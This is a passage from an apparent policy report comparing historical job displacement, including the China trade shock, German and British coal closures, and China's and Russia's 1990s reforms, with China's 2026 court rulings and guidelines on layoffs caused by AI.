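Imports can also rise because American factories are failing for other reasons. To allow for this, the three economists used the growth of China's exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries, which mostly reflects changes in China. They found that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points and wage income by about $550 a year per adult.

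With Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they later estimated that Chinese competition eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. That is 165,000 to 200,000 jobs a year, or slightly more than one in a thousand American jobs. German mines lost about 27,000 jobs a year between 1957 and 1970, which was also about one in a thousand of West Germany's jobs. So the American losses were not much faster relative to the size of the economy, and they began when national unemployment was fairly low. But furniture workers in North Carolina seldom had another industry nearby that was short of workers, as German miners had with steel.

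The national total is less certain than the local effects, because the method compares places and some less exposed places may have gained. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that about 40% of the loss of manufacturing jobs came from workplaces that stayed open but switched to activities such as research or wholesaling. Areas with many graduates gained a lot of service jobs, while much of the Midwest and South, where fewer people had degrees, gained few.

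Autor, Dorn and Hanson also used Social Security records, with Jae Song, to follow individual workers from 1992 to 2007. They compared workers whose industries faced heavy Chinese competition with similar workers in less exposed industries. Over the sixteen years, the more exposed workers earned less by a total of about half a year's pay. Low-paid workers lost the most, while high-paid workers usually moved to other employers without losing much.

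Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but in 2019 it was still reducing the share of people with jobs in the exposed areas. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two other economists reported in *Places versus People* (2025) that the number of jobs there had recovered. But the new jobs were mostly in lower-paid services such as health care and retail, and young adults and immigrants filled most of them. Few went to former factory workers. As in the cities where AT&T replaced its telephone operators, the recovery mostly helped people who entered the local job market later.

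### How voters responded

The factory closures affected elections but caused no wave of riots. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that areas hit harder by Chinese imports moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections after 2000. Hard-hit congressional districts with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those with a non-white majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. The economists calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as fast, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016, making her president. The election was so close in those states that many other things could also have changed the result.

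Politicians responded late, and their response did not restore the jobs. Autor and colleagues found no gain in employment in the industries protected by the Trump administration's 2018 and 2019 tariffs on Chinese goods, while foreign retaliation eliminated jobs, mainly in farming. Support for Trump still rose in the areas the tariffs were meant to help. So voters can reward a politician for trying to protect jobs even if the policy fails, which weakens the incentive to find one that works.

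### Trade adjustment assistance

The United States had a programme for these workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for people who lost their jobs because of imports. A group of workers, or someone acting for them, had to petition the Department of Labor, which investigated whether imports had contributed to the layoffs. Approved workers could get retraining and longer income support, though they usually had to train to get the income support.

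Trade adjustment assistance reached very few people. *The China Syndrome* estimates that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker raised government payments by about $58 per resident, roughly a tenth of the loss in wages per adult. Only 23 cents of the $58 came from the programme, while disability benefits accounted for about $8, more than thirty times as much. As in the British coalfields, disability benefits had become a substitute for unemployment support, and people who claim them rarely return to work.

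The aid seems to have worked for the people who received it. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with similar workers whose petitions went to strict ones, and found that those who got help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. The programme's main failing was that workers had to know about it and fit its rules. The owner of a diner next to a closed factory usually could not qualify. The programme stopped accepting new petitions in July 2022, when its legal authority lapsed.

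The cause of a job loss would be harder to prove in a similar programme for AI. An investigator can look up chair imports, but may struggle to tell whether a clerk lost her job because of software, a weak year or a new manager. General unemployment support avoids this problem because it does not depend on the cause.

### Whether slower closures did less harm

The pace of job losses does not predict the harm very well:

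| Case | Jobs lost per year | Job market | Main income support | Later employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German hard coal, 1957–70 | 27,000 | Very low unemployment for most of the period | Short-term aid, retraining and some early retirement | Most early leavers found other work nearby |
| German hard coal, 1970–2015 | 5,400 | Weak from the mid-1970s | Early retirement from 50 | Few dismissals, but high regional unemployment |
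| British coal, 1966–75 | 26,000 (planned) | Low unemployment at first | Transfers, redundancy pay and early retirement | Many moved to other pits or factories |
| English coal, 1984–97 | 13,000 | High unemployment for much of the period | Redundancy pay, then often sickness benefits | More than one coalfield man in five outside the labour force in 2001 |
| American jobs lost to Chinese imports, 1999–2011 | 165,000–200,000 | Fairly low unemployment until 2008 | Unemployment and disability benefits, with very little trade aid | Employment rates still lower in 2019 |

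Polanyi defended slowing enclosure because it gave people time to find other work. In the Ruhr, however, the effort to preserve mining also delayed the arrival of other work. Mining companies owned much of the land and refused to sell it to new employers, partly because they feared competition for workers. The state government eventually had to buy land itself. Dahlbeck and colleagues report that few large companies came, though the carmaker Opel, in Bochum, was an exception. *Lessons from six decades of hard coal production phase-out in Germany* (Climate Policy, 2020) describes how the Saarland, Germany's other large hard-coal region, encouraged new industries more actively and attracted Ford and several of its suppliers.

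Within the Ruhr, the places that lost their mines first are now better off. Mining began to decline in the south in the late 1950s, and the state opened universities there in the 1960s. Mining lasted longest in the north, where unemployment is still much higher. In 2016 the rate was 14.7% in the northern city of Gelsenkirchen and 6.7% in the Ennepe-Ruhr district in the south. The universities may explain more of this gap than the timing does, but the extra decades of mining clearly did not prevent high unemployment in the north.

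Delaying closure helps existing workers, though each further year seems to help them less. In *Coal phase-out could be cheaper than currently implemented in Germany*, von Lampe (2024) reports on a study of lignite, a soft brown coal that Germany plans to stop using by 2038. The researchers estimated that workers would lose €4.2 billion if the industry closed immediately, €2.2 billion if it closed by 2030 and €1.5 billion if it closed by 2038. Waiting until 2030 would save them €2 billion, but waiting another eight years would save them only €0.7 billion more.

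The German government is providing €5 billion so that coal workers can retire at 58 on a full pension. That is more than the workers would lose even if the industry closed at once. The researchers recommend subsidising moves to new jobs instead. Such subsidies make sense when other employers are hiring, as they were in the Ruhr around 1960, but they would have done much less for a 50-year-old miner there in 1987.

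## China's state-firm layoffs and Russia's rapid reform in the 1990s

In the 1990s the governments of China and Russia each restructured a whole economy and chose when to begin. China's leaders protected most state workers' jobs for almost two decades, then ordered tens of millions of layoffs. Russia's leaders freed most prices overnight and privatised most large firms within about two years, but those firms dismissed relatively few people and often stopped paying their workers on time. Machines caused few of these losses, but the two cases are still useful because governments rarely try to set the pace of change for so much of the labour market at once.

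### How China delayed its layoffs

When reform began in 1978, China's leaders had no plan to shrink the state sector. They let state factories sell output above their official quotas and allowed non-state firms to compete. *Economic restructuring and retirement in urban China* (Giles 2009) describes how these competitors, many of them in townships and villages, made large profits by undercutting state prices. State employment still grew until 1996, so new jobs appeared well before state jobs were lost.

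Protecting jobs at state firms became expensive as the firms lost customers. OECD's *Labour market aspects of state enterprise reform in China* puts surplus labour at 20–25% of industrial employment in state firms. It reports that concern for social stability kept restructuring gradual until the cost of loss-making firms forced the government to speed up. By the mid-1990s, the losses threatened the solvency of the state-controlled banks.

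In September 1997 Jiang Zemin, the Communist Party's general secretary, told a party congress that state firms should cut staff to become more efficient, and that the state should keep large firms and let go of small ones. In *Xiagang*, an essay named after the Chinese term for being laid off, Hurst shows that factories in the northeast had already shed perhaps millions of workers without reporting it. After the congress, firms received quotas for the share of staff to lay off. To meet these quotas, some firms laid off workers they needed. This happened mostly in places that had avoided large layoffs until then, including prosperous cities such as Shanghai.

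The political scientist Dorothy Solinger argues in *China's Old Working Class* (2022) that these layoffs were a choice by leaders preparing to join the World Trade Organization, not a result of market forces. She cites a World Bank finding that employment in state and urban collective firms fell from 145 million in 1994 to 72 million in 2006, or by about 6 million jobs a year. The number of people laid off was smaller, because some workers retired or stayed on at firms that changed owners. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026), which follows 73,728 firms already on record in 1998, finds that privatisation itself also reduced employment by allowing firms to shed surplus workers.

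### Support for laid-off workers

From 1998, every state firm that laid people off had to open a re-employment centre. *China's Social Security and Its Policy* (State Council Information Office, 2004) reports that the centres paid a living allowance for up to three years and kept up workers' pension and health contributions. Anyone still unemployed could then draw unemployment insurance for up to two years, and after that a poor household could apply for a minimum income called the *dibao*. The local government, the firm and social insurance funds were each supposed to pay a third of a centre's costs. The design was weak because the firms with the most people to support were often the least able to pay.

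The government reported that 24 million people registered at the centres between 1998 and 2003 and that nearly 19 million of them found new jobs. But China Daily (2003) reported that the re-employment rate fell from 42% in 1999 to 30% in 2001. Giles's preferred estimate puts unemployment among registered city residents at 11.1% in 2002, far above the official rate, which left out most laid-off workers.

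Coverage was also much worse than officials said. In Xinhua's *17 million former SOE employees get jobs in China* (2002), the labour minister claimed that 90% of laid-off workers had received help from the centres. In a survey of 66 cities that year, only 28% of people who called themselves laid off were receiving benefits. Some of the others may have used up their three years. But Giles, Albert Park and Fang Cai also found that public programmes had limited coverage when they surveyed five large cities in late 2001 for *How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?*. They found that most people who left jobs relied on relatives, mainly in their own household.

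Older workers were better protected, since most who retired early got their pensions. Giles thinks the long delay helped, because by the late 1990s more of the surplus workers were old enough to retire, and young people had known since about 1992 not to count on a state job for life. The support also affected how quickly people went back to work. Men who could draw unemployment benefits were 34% less likely to find a job within a year, while women with a child of college age were 58% more likely than other women to do so.

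*Parental Job Loss and Children's Health Ten Years After the Massive Layoff* (Liu and Zhao, 2011) found that children's health suffered when their fathers lost jobs in China's state-firm layoffs, but not when their mothers did.

### Protests and concessions

In March 2002 tens of thousands of workers marched for more than a week in Liaoyang, an industrial city in northeastern China. Lee's *The Liaoyang Strike and the Unmaking of Mao's Working Class* describes workers from as many as twenty factories demanding unpaid wages, pensions and allowances, and the removal of a local leader they considered corrupt. Some laid-off workers had not received their monthly allowance of 180 yuan, then about $22.

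Chinese state and collective firms owed wages to 14 million workers in 2000, up from 2.6 million in 1993. The police counted 8,700 protests and similar incidents in 1993, 32,000 in 1999 and 58,000 in 2003. Job losses explain only some of this increase, because farmers and others also took part and the count kept rising after layoffs slowed.

Officials in Liaoyang quickly paid most of what the workers were owed. Two protest leaders went to prison for four to seven years, and party investigators had several of the accused officials arrested, demoted or removed. Human Rights Watch notes that most labour protesters were laid off, unemployed or retired, so their protests didn't stop production and the authorities could usually wait. American dockworkers had much more leverage because their strikes stopped trade.

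Housing also helped prevent unrest. State workers had been able to buy their flats below the market price, so those who lost their jobs still owned a home. Lee thinks this gave them a stake in the reforms that had eliminated their jobs.

Solinger sees the dibao, which became a national programme in 1999, as another attempt to pacify protesters. In a 2007 survey in six cities, at most 7% of respondents thought it covered their basic needs. Recipients could also lose money by working. A man in Chongqing earned 500 yuan from odd jobs over four months and lost 840 yuan in benefits as a result.

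Layoffs slowed from about 2005, and the government's response to the 2008 financial crisis almost stopped them. By then most of the surplus workers had gone. The party managed the pace of the transition, deciding when the layoffs would start and largely getting the reductions it wanted. But the promised support failed in many cities, and the government improved it partly because people protested.

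### Russia's unpaid wages

On 2 January 1992, a week after the Soviet Union dissolved, Boris Yeltsin's government freed most Russian prices. They rose about 26-fold that year, which wiped out most people's savings. In October the government began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state firms. By mid-1994 it had privatised roughly 15,000 medium and large firms, and in most of them managers and workers together held a majority of the shares.

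Russian output fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998, yet unemployment rose only gradually, from about 5% in 1992 to 13% in 1998. A factory that lost 40% of its sales could dismiss 40 of every 100 workers, or it could keep all 100 and pay them less. Several things favoured keeping them:

- Dismissed workers were entitled to severance pay, which a firm short of cash could not afford.
- Until 1996 a tax on high average wages rewarded firms for keeping low-paid people on the books, because they brought the average down.
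- Many firms provided housing, clinics and nurseries, so workers had a reason to stay even when their pay was late.
- Managers could still hope for government credit. Aghion and Blanchard (1994), in *On the Speed of Transition in Central Europe*, contrast Russia with Poland, where the government steadily cut off subsidies and easy loans.

By the late 1990s more than half of Russian employees were waiting for overdue wages. Inflation also reduced the value of late wages. In 1994 prices rose by about 10% a month, so a wage that arrived three months late had lost about a quarter of its value (1/1.1³ ≈ 0.75).

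The American employers who made Hoover's pledge kept hourly wages fixed and cut jobs and hours, whereas Russian employers preserved many jobs by cutting pay. Nobody had designed the Russian arrangement, and the workers had not agreed to the pay cuts.

### The dispute over deaths

Russian men's life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) blamed part of the rise in deaths across the region on mass privatisation, the rapid transfer of many large state firms to private owners. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in 25 post-communist countries and, after allowing for other influences, associated mass privatisation with a 12.8% rise. They proposed that deaths rose because people lost their jobs and their employers' health and social care at the same time (Medical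 Xpress, 2009).

The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach tried to reproduce the result in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). They concentrated on the former Soviet Union because the original study had found no such link in Central and Eastern Europe. The link did not hold up when they recalculated which countries had privatised and when, allowed a short delay before privatisation could affect deaths, or let each country have its own mortality trend. *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski, 2010) used the same data and also challenged the finding. Gerry published a further reply in 2012.

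Poland is a popular but weak counterexample to the claim that mass privatisation raised death rates. The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* repeats a point from The Economist that Poland also went through "shock therapy" without a similar rise in deaths, but Poland freed its prices quickly and privatised slowly. By the end of 1993, it had privatised only about a quarter of its state firms. The Czech Republic is a better counterexample, because it gave away much of its industry through vouchers and its death rates fell.

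Job loss is also a doubtful explanation for the rise in Russian deaths, which was fastest while most firms were keeping their workers. Alcohol probably mattered more. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking had reduced deaths in the late 1980s, and after it ended vodka became cheap compared with other goods. The claim that mass privatisation raised the death rate is unproven, but the reforms may still have harmed people's health through inflation, unpaid wages and the loss of savings, whoever owned the factories.

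### A model of how fast to close state firms

Aghion and Blanchard asked how quickly a government can shrink state firms without harming the private firms that are supposed to replace them. Their model, which they based on Poland, has four steps:

1. State firms restructure and dismiss some of their workers.
2. Unemployed people compete for jobs, which holds down private wages and raises the profit on each new worker.
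3. Private firms find it hard to borrow, so they expand out of profits. Higher profits therefore mean more new jobs.
4. The government pays unemployment benefits from a tax on everyone who still has a job. As unemployment rises, there are more people to support and fewer to tax, so the tax on each job goes up and profits fall.

When unemployment is low, the effect on wages is stronger and a little more unemployment speeds up private hiring. When it is high, the effect on taxes takes over. If *U* is the unemployment rate, the number of new private jobs each year, as a share of the labour force, is

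*H* = *a* × *U*/(*U* + *ca*) × (*y* − *rc* − *b*/(1 − *U*)).

Here *y* is what a private worker produces, *b* is the unemployment benefit and *r* is the interest rate. *a* measures how strongly hiring responds to profit, and *c* measures how much better off a worker must be with a private job than without one. The next table shows rounded results for invented values (*y* = 1, *b* = 0.5, *r* = 0.05, *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 1).

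| Unemployment | Wage | Tax per worker | Profit per worker | New private jobs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 1.4% of the labour force |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 2.0% |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 2.2% |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 1.8% |
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.9% |

If restructuring puts 2% of the labour force out of work each year, unemployment rises to about 10%, where private firms create jobs as fast as state firms cut them, and stays there until the state sector has gone. If restructuring puts 2.5% out of work each year, private hiring can't keep up, because it peaks at about 2.2% of the labour force a year. Unemployment and taxes then climb until private firms become unprofitable and close. The same can happen at the 2% pace if the first shock pushes unemployment above about 26%, because private firms then create jobs for less than 2% of the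 labour force a year and the economy never recovers.

Expectations can also cause a collapse. Foreign investors who fear high unemployment and a political backlash may stay away, and their absence then helps cause both. Aghion and Blanchard suggest that the government promise to suspend restructuring if unemployment passes a set level. In their model, this makes the reform more believable because investors no longer have to fear runaway unemployment. But they admit that in practice investors might take the promise as a sign that state firms will get more subsidies.

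Workers can slow the process too. Polish workers' councils could in effect veto a privatisation, and people resist losing their jobs when other jobs are scarce. In 1992 only 2.3% of unemployed Poles found a job each month, compared with about 25% of unemployed Americans. Aghion and Blanchard therefore advised Poland to encourage new private firms first and restructure the old ones later. Polish unemployment fell from about 16% at the end of 1993 to about 10% by 1998, which fits their forecast of a slow decline, though it later rose again.

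Aghion and Blanchard's advice assumes that unreformed state firms can continue as they are. They accept that moving too slowly could also make the transition fail if these firms would shrink anyway. The economist Patrick Kehoe objected in a published comment that their model does not explain why output per worker fell sharply in Poland, mainly inside state firms. In the model, output per worker rises as people move to better firms.

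China avoided much of the tax problem, partly because it already had a large non-state sector and partly, it seems, because it left many unemployed people without benefits. The United States could face the problem if AI displaced workers quickly, since its government relies heavily on taxes on employment. In the model, lower wages help because growing firms need workers, but firms that can use AI instead may not hire many more people when wages fall.

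### The case for speed

Supporters of rapid reform argued that a reforming government may have little time before its opponents organise, so it should make changes that are hard to undo. Poland gives this argument some support. In 1993, voters angry about unemployment replaced the reformers with parties rooted in the old communist organisations, but the new government at first broadly kept the existing policies.

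Delay also gives insiders time to enrich themselves. In Polish state firms, profits fell from 28% of sales in 1989 to 4% in 1993. Falling demand was one cause, but Aghion and Blanchard also found that workers were taking the profits as wages while investment stayed low. In Russia, the government freed most prices at once but kept the domestic price of oil far below the world price. Anyone with an export licence could buy oil cheaply at home, sell it abroad at a large profit, and spend some of the money lobbying to keep the controls.

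China's slower reform had the same weakness. Hurst studied a machine-tool plant in Hubei province that became a private company between 1996 and 1997. Workers had to pay to keep their shares while their jobs were at risk. Those who could not pay lost their shares to managers and better-off workers at auction. By 2011 the company was thriving, with 40% of its former workforce.

But fast privatisation did not keep insiders out either. Russia's voucher programme left many managers in control of their firms, and weak courts did little to stop them stripping the assets. In the Czech Republic, fund managers who had collected people's vouchers moved valuable assets out of the companies they controlled. Privatising quickly gives insiders less time to organise, but it also gives the government less time to write and enforce rules for the new owners.

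### Starting conditions and state capacity

Fischer and Sahay (2000) compared the former communist countries in *The Transition Economies After Ten Years* and concluded that those that reformed faster recovered sooner. But countries with better prospects may also have found it easier to reform quickly. Many of the successful ones were close to Western Europe and had spent less time under communism than Russia had.

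Among former Soviet republics, the pace of reform is a poor predictor of how far output fell. Ukraine freed prices and privatised more slowly than Russia, and its output fell by more than half. Uzbekistan also reformed slowly, but its output fell by only about a fifth, partly because it could export cotton and gold.

About 70% of Chinese workers were in farming in 1978, so new firms could recruit from the countryside without taking workers from state factories. In Russia, about one worker in seven was in farming, and nearly everyone already worked for the state or a collective farm. New Russian firms had to draw most of their workers from those employers, so Russia could not simply have copied China's sequence.

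The difference in state capacity was at least as important. Campos and Coricelli (2002) list the collapse of institutions among the basic facts of transition in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. China's Communist Party stayed in power throughout and could give a factory in Shanghai a quota and expect the factory to meet it. Yeltsin's government could not rely on its central bank, which began lending heavily to struggling firms in summer 1992 while ministers were trying to reduce inflation.

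Starting conditions do not excuse every decision. In 1995 the Russian government, short of money before an election, let a few bankers take over valuable oil and metal companies cheaply in exchange for loans. The Soviet legacy did not force it to make this deal. China's leaders likewise chose to order layoffs faster than many local governments could pay for them. In both countries a few officials could start the changes by decree, but support for workers depended on thousands of factories and local offices that often had no money.

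## China's court rulings and employment guidelines on AI

In the late 1990s, China's government could give state factories quotas for layoffs. Many of the employers now replacing people with AI are private companies, so the government has to influence them less directly. Courts have applied existing dismissal law to layoffs involving AI, and in October 2026 the central government issued guidelines on AI and employment. Meanwhile, it is pressing companies to adopt AI quickly.

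### The Hangzhou ruling

Zhou, whose full name the court did not publish, worked for a financial technology company in Hangzhou, checking whether a large language model's answers to users were accurate. He earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,650) a month. In early 2025 the company offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan, and dismissed him when he refused. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, he learned only during arbitration that the company thought AI could do the checking.

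The arbitrators sided with Zhou, and so did a district court when the company sued. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected the company's appeal and published the case on 28 April 2026. The company had to pay him more than 260,000 yuan.

Under China's Labour Contract Law, an employer can dismiss a worker who has done nothing wrong if a "major change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Judges have traditionally reserved this ground for events that no employer could have prevented, such as natural disasters or a government-ordered relocation (Tolomia, 2026, *China is trying to stop AI from becoming a layoff machine*).

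Zhou's employer argued that AI was a change of this kind. The court disagreed, because the company had chosen to adopt AI to save money. The company was not shrinking or in financial difficulty, and nothing had made Zhou's contract impossible to carry out. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) adds that the district court considered the offer of a job at 40% less pay unreasonable.

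The reasoning makes sense, because if employers' own decisions counted as objective changes, they could create grounds for dismissal whenever they liked. But competition can leave a company little choice about automating. If every rival has automated its checking and cut its prices, a company that still pays people to check will lose money, and it can then cite the financial difficulty that Zhou's employer lacked. The protection may therefore be weakest in very competitive industries and in recessions, when firms are most likely to automate.

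Other authorities had already reasoned the same way. In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau published the case of a man named Liu, who had collected map data by hand since 2009. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), his employer switched to automated collection in early 2024, then closed his division and dismissed him. He too won compensation. In June 2026 a Guangzhou court published a decision in favour of a graphic designer named Wei. His employer had already paid him 41,000 yuan in severance, and the court ordered it to pay another 35,000 yuan ($5,200), according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

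### What employers can still do

The rulings are narrower than the claim in several headlines that Chinese companies can no longer lay people off because of AI. *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) reports a statement in which the Hangzhou court said companies could not *unilaterally* dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress. A company can still give all of Zhou's work to a program if it moves him to a comparable job or pays him enough that he agrees to leave. It can also let a fixed-term contract run out and pay ordinary severance.

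A separate provision of Chinese law lists "major technological innovation" as a valid reason for large layoffs. It applies when an employer cuts at least 20 people, or at least a tenth of its staff. The employer must first try changing the workers' contracts, then consult the workforce and report its plan to the labour authorities. None of the three published cases was decided under this provision. Unless courts interpret it narrowly, a company might find it easier to justify replacing many workers with AI than replacing one.

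Breaking the rules is also fairly cheap under these rulings. Zhou's compensation equaled 10.4 months of his old salary. If the program that replaced him cost almost nothing to run, the company would recover the money in less than a year. If only half of the people in Zhou's position sued, the average dismissal would cost about five months' salary.

Severance is ordinarily a month's pay for each year worked, up to certain limits, and the penalty for unlawful dismissal is normally twice that. Someone unlawfully dismissed after fifteen years would get about 30 months' pay, while someone dismissed after one year would get two. So the law does most to slow the replacement of long-serving staff and does little for people who have just started work.

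The Hangzhou decision does not bind courts elsewhere. Chinese courts publish "typical cases" as guidance, and only certain cases chosen by the Supreme People's Court have a stronger formal status. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, still expects courts to check whether an employer negotiated fairly and offered training and another position. It is unclear how large a pay cut courts would accept, and a court that rejected a 40% cut might allow a 10% cut.

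This is still much more protection than most American workers have. Europe's protections are closer to China's than Tolomia suggests. Tolomia's claim that the European Union has no equivalent is based on the EU's AI Act, but national labour laws govern most dismissals. French law, for example, allows dismissals because of technological change, but the employer must first look for another position for the worker. Guang Li, a specialist in Chinese employment law at Taylor Wessing, told Michigan Public that China's rules are in some respects more protective than Germany's.

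### The October 2026 guidelines

On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines on AI and employment. They contain 18 tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Many of the tasks concern training, new occupations and better job-matching services. The full text, in 凤凰网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), is addressed to provincial governments and central ministries, so it places few direct duties on companies.

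The measures that bear most directly on displacement differ a good deal in strength:

| Measure | Who would act | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Assess job risks when reviewing AI projects that could cause large job losses, in "market-access fields" | Officials | Required |
| Assess job risks of AI projects in other fields | Officials | "In light of actual conditions" |
| Control the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries | Officials | An instruction to be cautious, with no limits or penalties |
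| Give workers advance notice, help them change jobs and explore an "unemployment buffer period" | Employers | Encouraged |
| Pay unemployment insurance in full and on time to insured people who qualify | Officials | Required under existing rules |
| Include AI in contingency plans for mass unemployment | Officials | Required |

"Market-access fields" probably means industries that companies need government permission to enter, which would probably include driverless taxi services. An accounting firm that buys a program to do its clerks' work usually needs no approval, so there may be no review where the risk could be assessed. The firmest requirement in the guidelines may therefore miss much of the office work that AI is best at.

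When a project would eliminate many jobs, the guidelines require officials to arrange help for the workers to find other jobs, but don't tell officials to reject or delay the project. In practice, the assessment may turn out to be a way to plan support for displaced workers rather than to slow such projects.

The instruction on labour-intensive industries comes closest to slowing the adoption of AI. Officials are supposed to promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and to limit the harm to workers elsewhere as far as possible. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told 北京日报 (*防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击*, 2026) that the aim is to prevent a large short-term shock to the labour market. He thinks the risks are manageable if the technology advances gradually and people have time to change industries or learn new skills. His argument is close to Polanyi's defence of the laws against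 enclosure, and both depend on other industries hiring.

The "unemployment buffer period" could delay dismissals as well as support workers, but the guidelines do not specify how long it should last. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that they also do not specify how buffer periods, retraining and income support will be funded. If a call centre gives 500 agents it no longer needs six months' notice at 6,000 yuan a month, the delay costs it 18 million yuan. Few companies are likely to volunteer for that when a rival can avoid the cost by giving no extra notice. Many of the re-employment centres of 1998 ran short of money even though they had a fixed time limit and a formula for sharing the cost.

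The guidelines are more specific about finance for AI companies. Qualifying AI start-ups can get special loans for keeping and adding jobs, and state investment funds will support AI firms. The government also wants poorer inland regions to take on work such as labelling data for AI systems. These jobs may not last. Zhou did similar work, checking AI output, until the company decided that AI could do it.

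The promise to pay benefits on time applies only to people already covered by social insurance, though the government plans to extend it to more gig and freelance workers. The economist Cai argues in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* that a smooth transition also requires reforming household registration, which ties many public benefits to a person's official home. Without that reform, a migrant who loses a job in Guangzhou may have little local support.

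### The "AI Plus" drive

The government's more ambitious targets are for adopting AI. The Chinese text of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), a national programme usually known as "AI Plus", sets a goal of more than 70% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030 (国务院 2025). Officials have no numerical target for limiting displacement. The adoption targets do not measure how much work AI takes over, since a phone with a built-in assistant could count towards them.

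Some local governments want to go faster. 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) set targets for Chongqing, a municipality of about 30 million people, of 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027, a year ahead of the national schedule. In Shanghai, even the labour bureau has been promoting AI. 上海市人力资源和社会保障局's *上海市支持人工智能赋能人力资源服务业转型升级的若干措施* (2025) gives recruitment and personnel firms that adopt AI favourable access to vouchers for computing power and AI models.

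The October guidelines did not replace this programme. Two weeks before they appeared, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly called for every industry to promote AI vigorously, according to 第一财经's *中共中央、国务院：全面实施“人工智能+”行动* (2026). Those bodies outrank the General Office that issued the jobs guidelines, so an official who has to choose between speed and caution will probably give their call more weight.

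The two policies can conflict in the textile industry, which employs many people and so seems an obvious place for caution. But in June 2026 two central agencies began a campaign to put on the order of ten thousand humanoid robots to work by the end of the year. *人工智能+”行动全面实施 智能经济打开增长新空间* (经济参考报, 2026) reports that some are already working in textile, car and electronics factories. One manufacturer, AgiBot, shipped more than 8,600 robots in the first half of the year, about ten times as many as before. These numbers are small compared with China's factory workforce, and some of the robots may be doing jobs that employers struggle to fill. The central government has not explained how local officials should decide which jobs are hard to fill.

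Local officials also have reasons to protect employment. The national employment plan of June 2026, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划*, makes avoiding large-scale unemployment its minimum requirement. Campante and colleagues found that Beijing has tended to transfer local party leaders after strikes. But these pressures mainly discourage large, visible layoffs. The government's headline job target counts people who start urban jobs and subtracts only those who retire or die, so a clerk who loses her job does not lower the figure, and she raises it if she finds another.

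Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, doubts that the government can seek dominance in AI and then object when companies use it to replace workers. Michigan Public expects competition for jobs to get worse as China races the United States in AI. Still, protecting jobs in local government offices would conflict less with that race than protecting jobs in export industries.

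### Enforcement so far

Three published cases that workers won are weak evidence that Chinese workers can usually stop or delay their replacement. Courts and labour bureaus chose these cases as examples, and there is no reliable count of similar cases that workers lost or never brought. Friedman says the state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

Hangzhou's courts handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, almost 62% more than in 2024. A growing number involved AI or big data, according to Sixth Tone, but the court's figures do not include that number. The increase came before the Zhou ruling became public, so it is not evidence that the ruling encouraged people to sue.

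Winning a case may not restore a worker's career. Zhou received money but did not get his old job back, and at 35 he is already too old for many Chinese technology companies, according to Michigan Public. His case went through arbitration and two courts, and a worker without savings might have to accept a poor settlement instead of waiting.

The rulings may also make displacement by AI harder to see. Some American executives seem to blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, but Chinese employers now have a reason to attribute AI layoffs to weak sales. They would have to prove that explanation if a worker sued, but many workers will not sue, so official statistics could miss AI's role.

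Neither the rulings nor the guidelines prevent a company from avoiding dismissals by leaving jobs unfilled or moving work to a contractor. There is no good evidence yet on how many Chinese employers do this. In June 2026, nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 who wanted work could not find it, but a slow economy and strong competition among graduates could explain much of that. In their research review, *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, 李 and 王 (2026) call for better measures of how far firms have actually adopted AI and how it affects young and entry-level workers.

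Official adoption figures show why such measures are necessary. Xinhua reported that just over 30% of larger manufacturers used AI at the end of 2025. Ten months later, *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) put adoption in "key industries" above 80%. The two figures probably cover different industries and define adoption differently, so they cannot show how quickly adoption grew or how many jobs it eliminated. Urban unemployment averaged 5.2% in the first eight months of 2026, which is consistent with little displacement nationally but also with heavy job losses in a few occupations.

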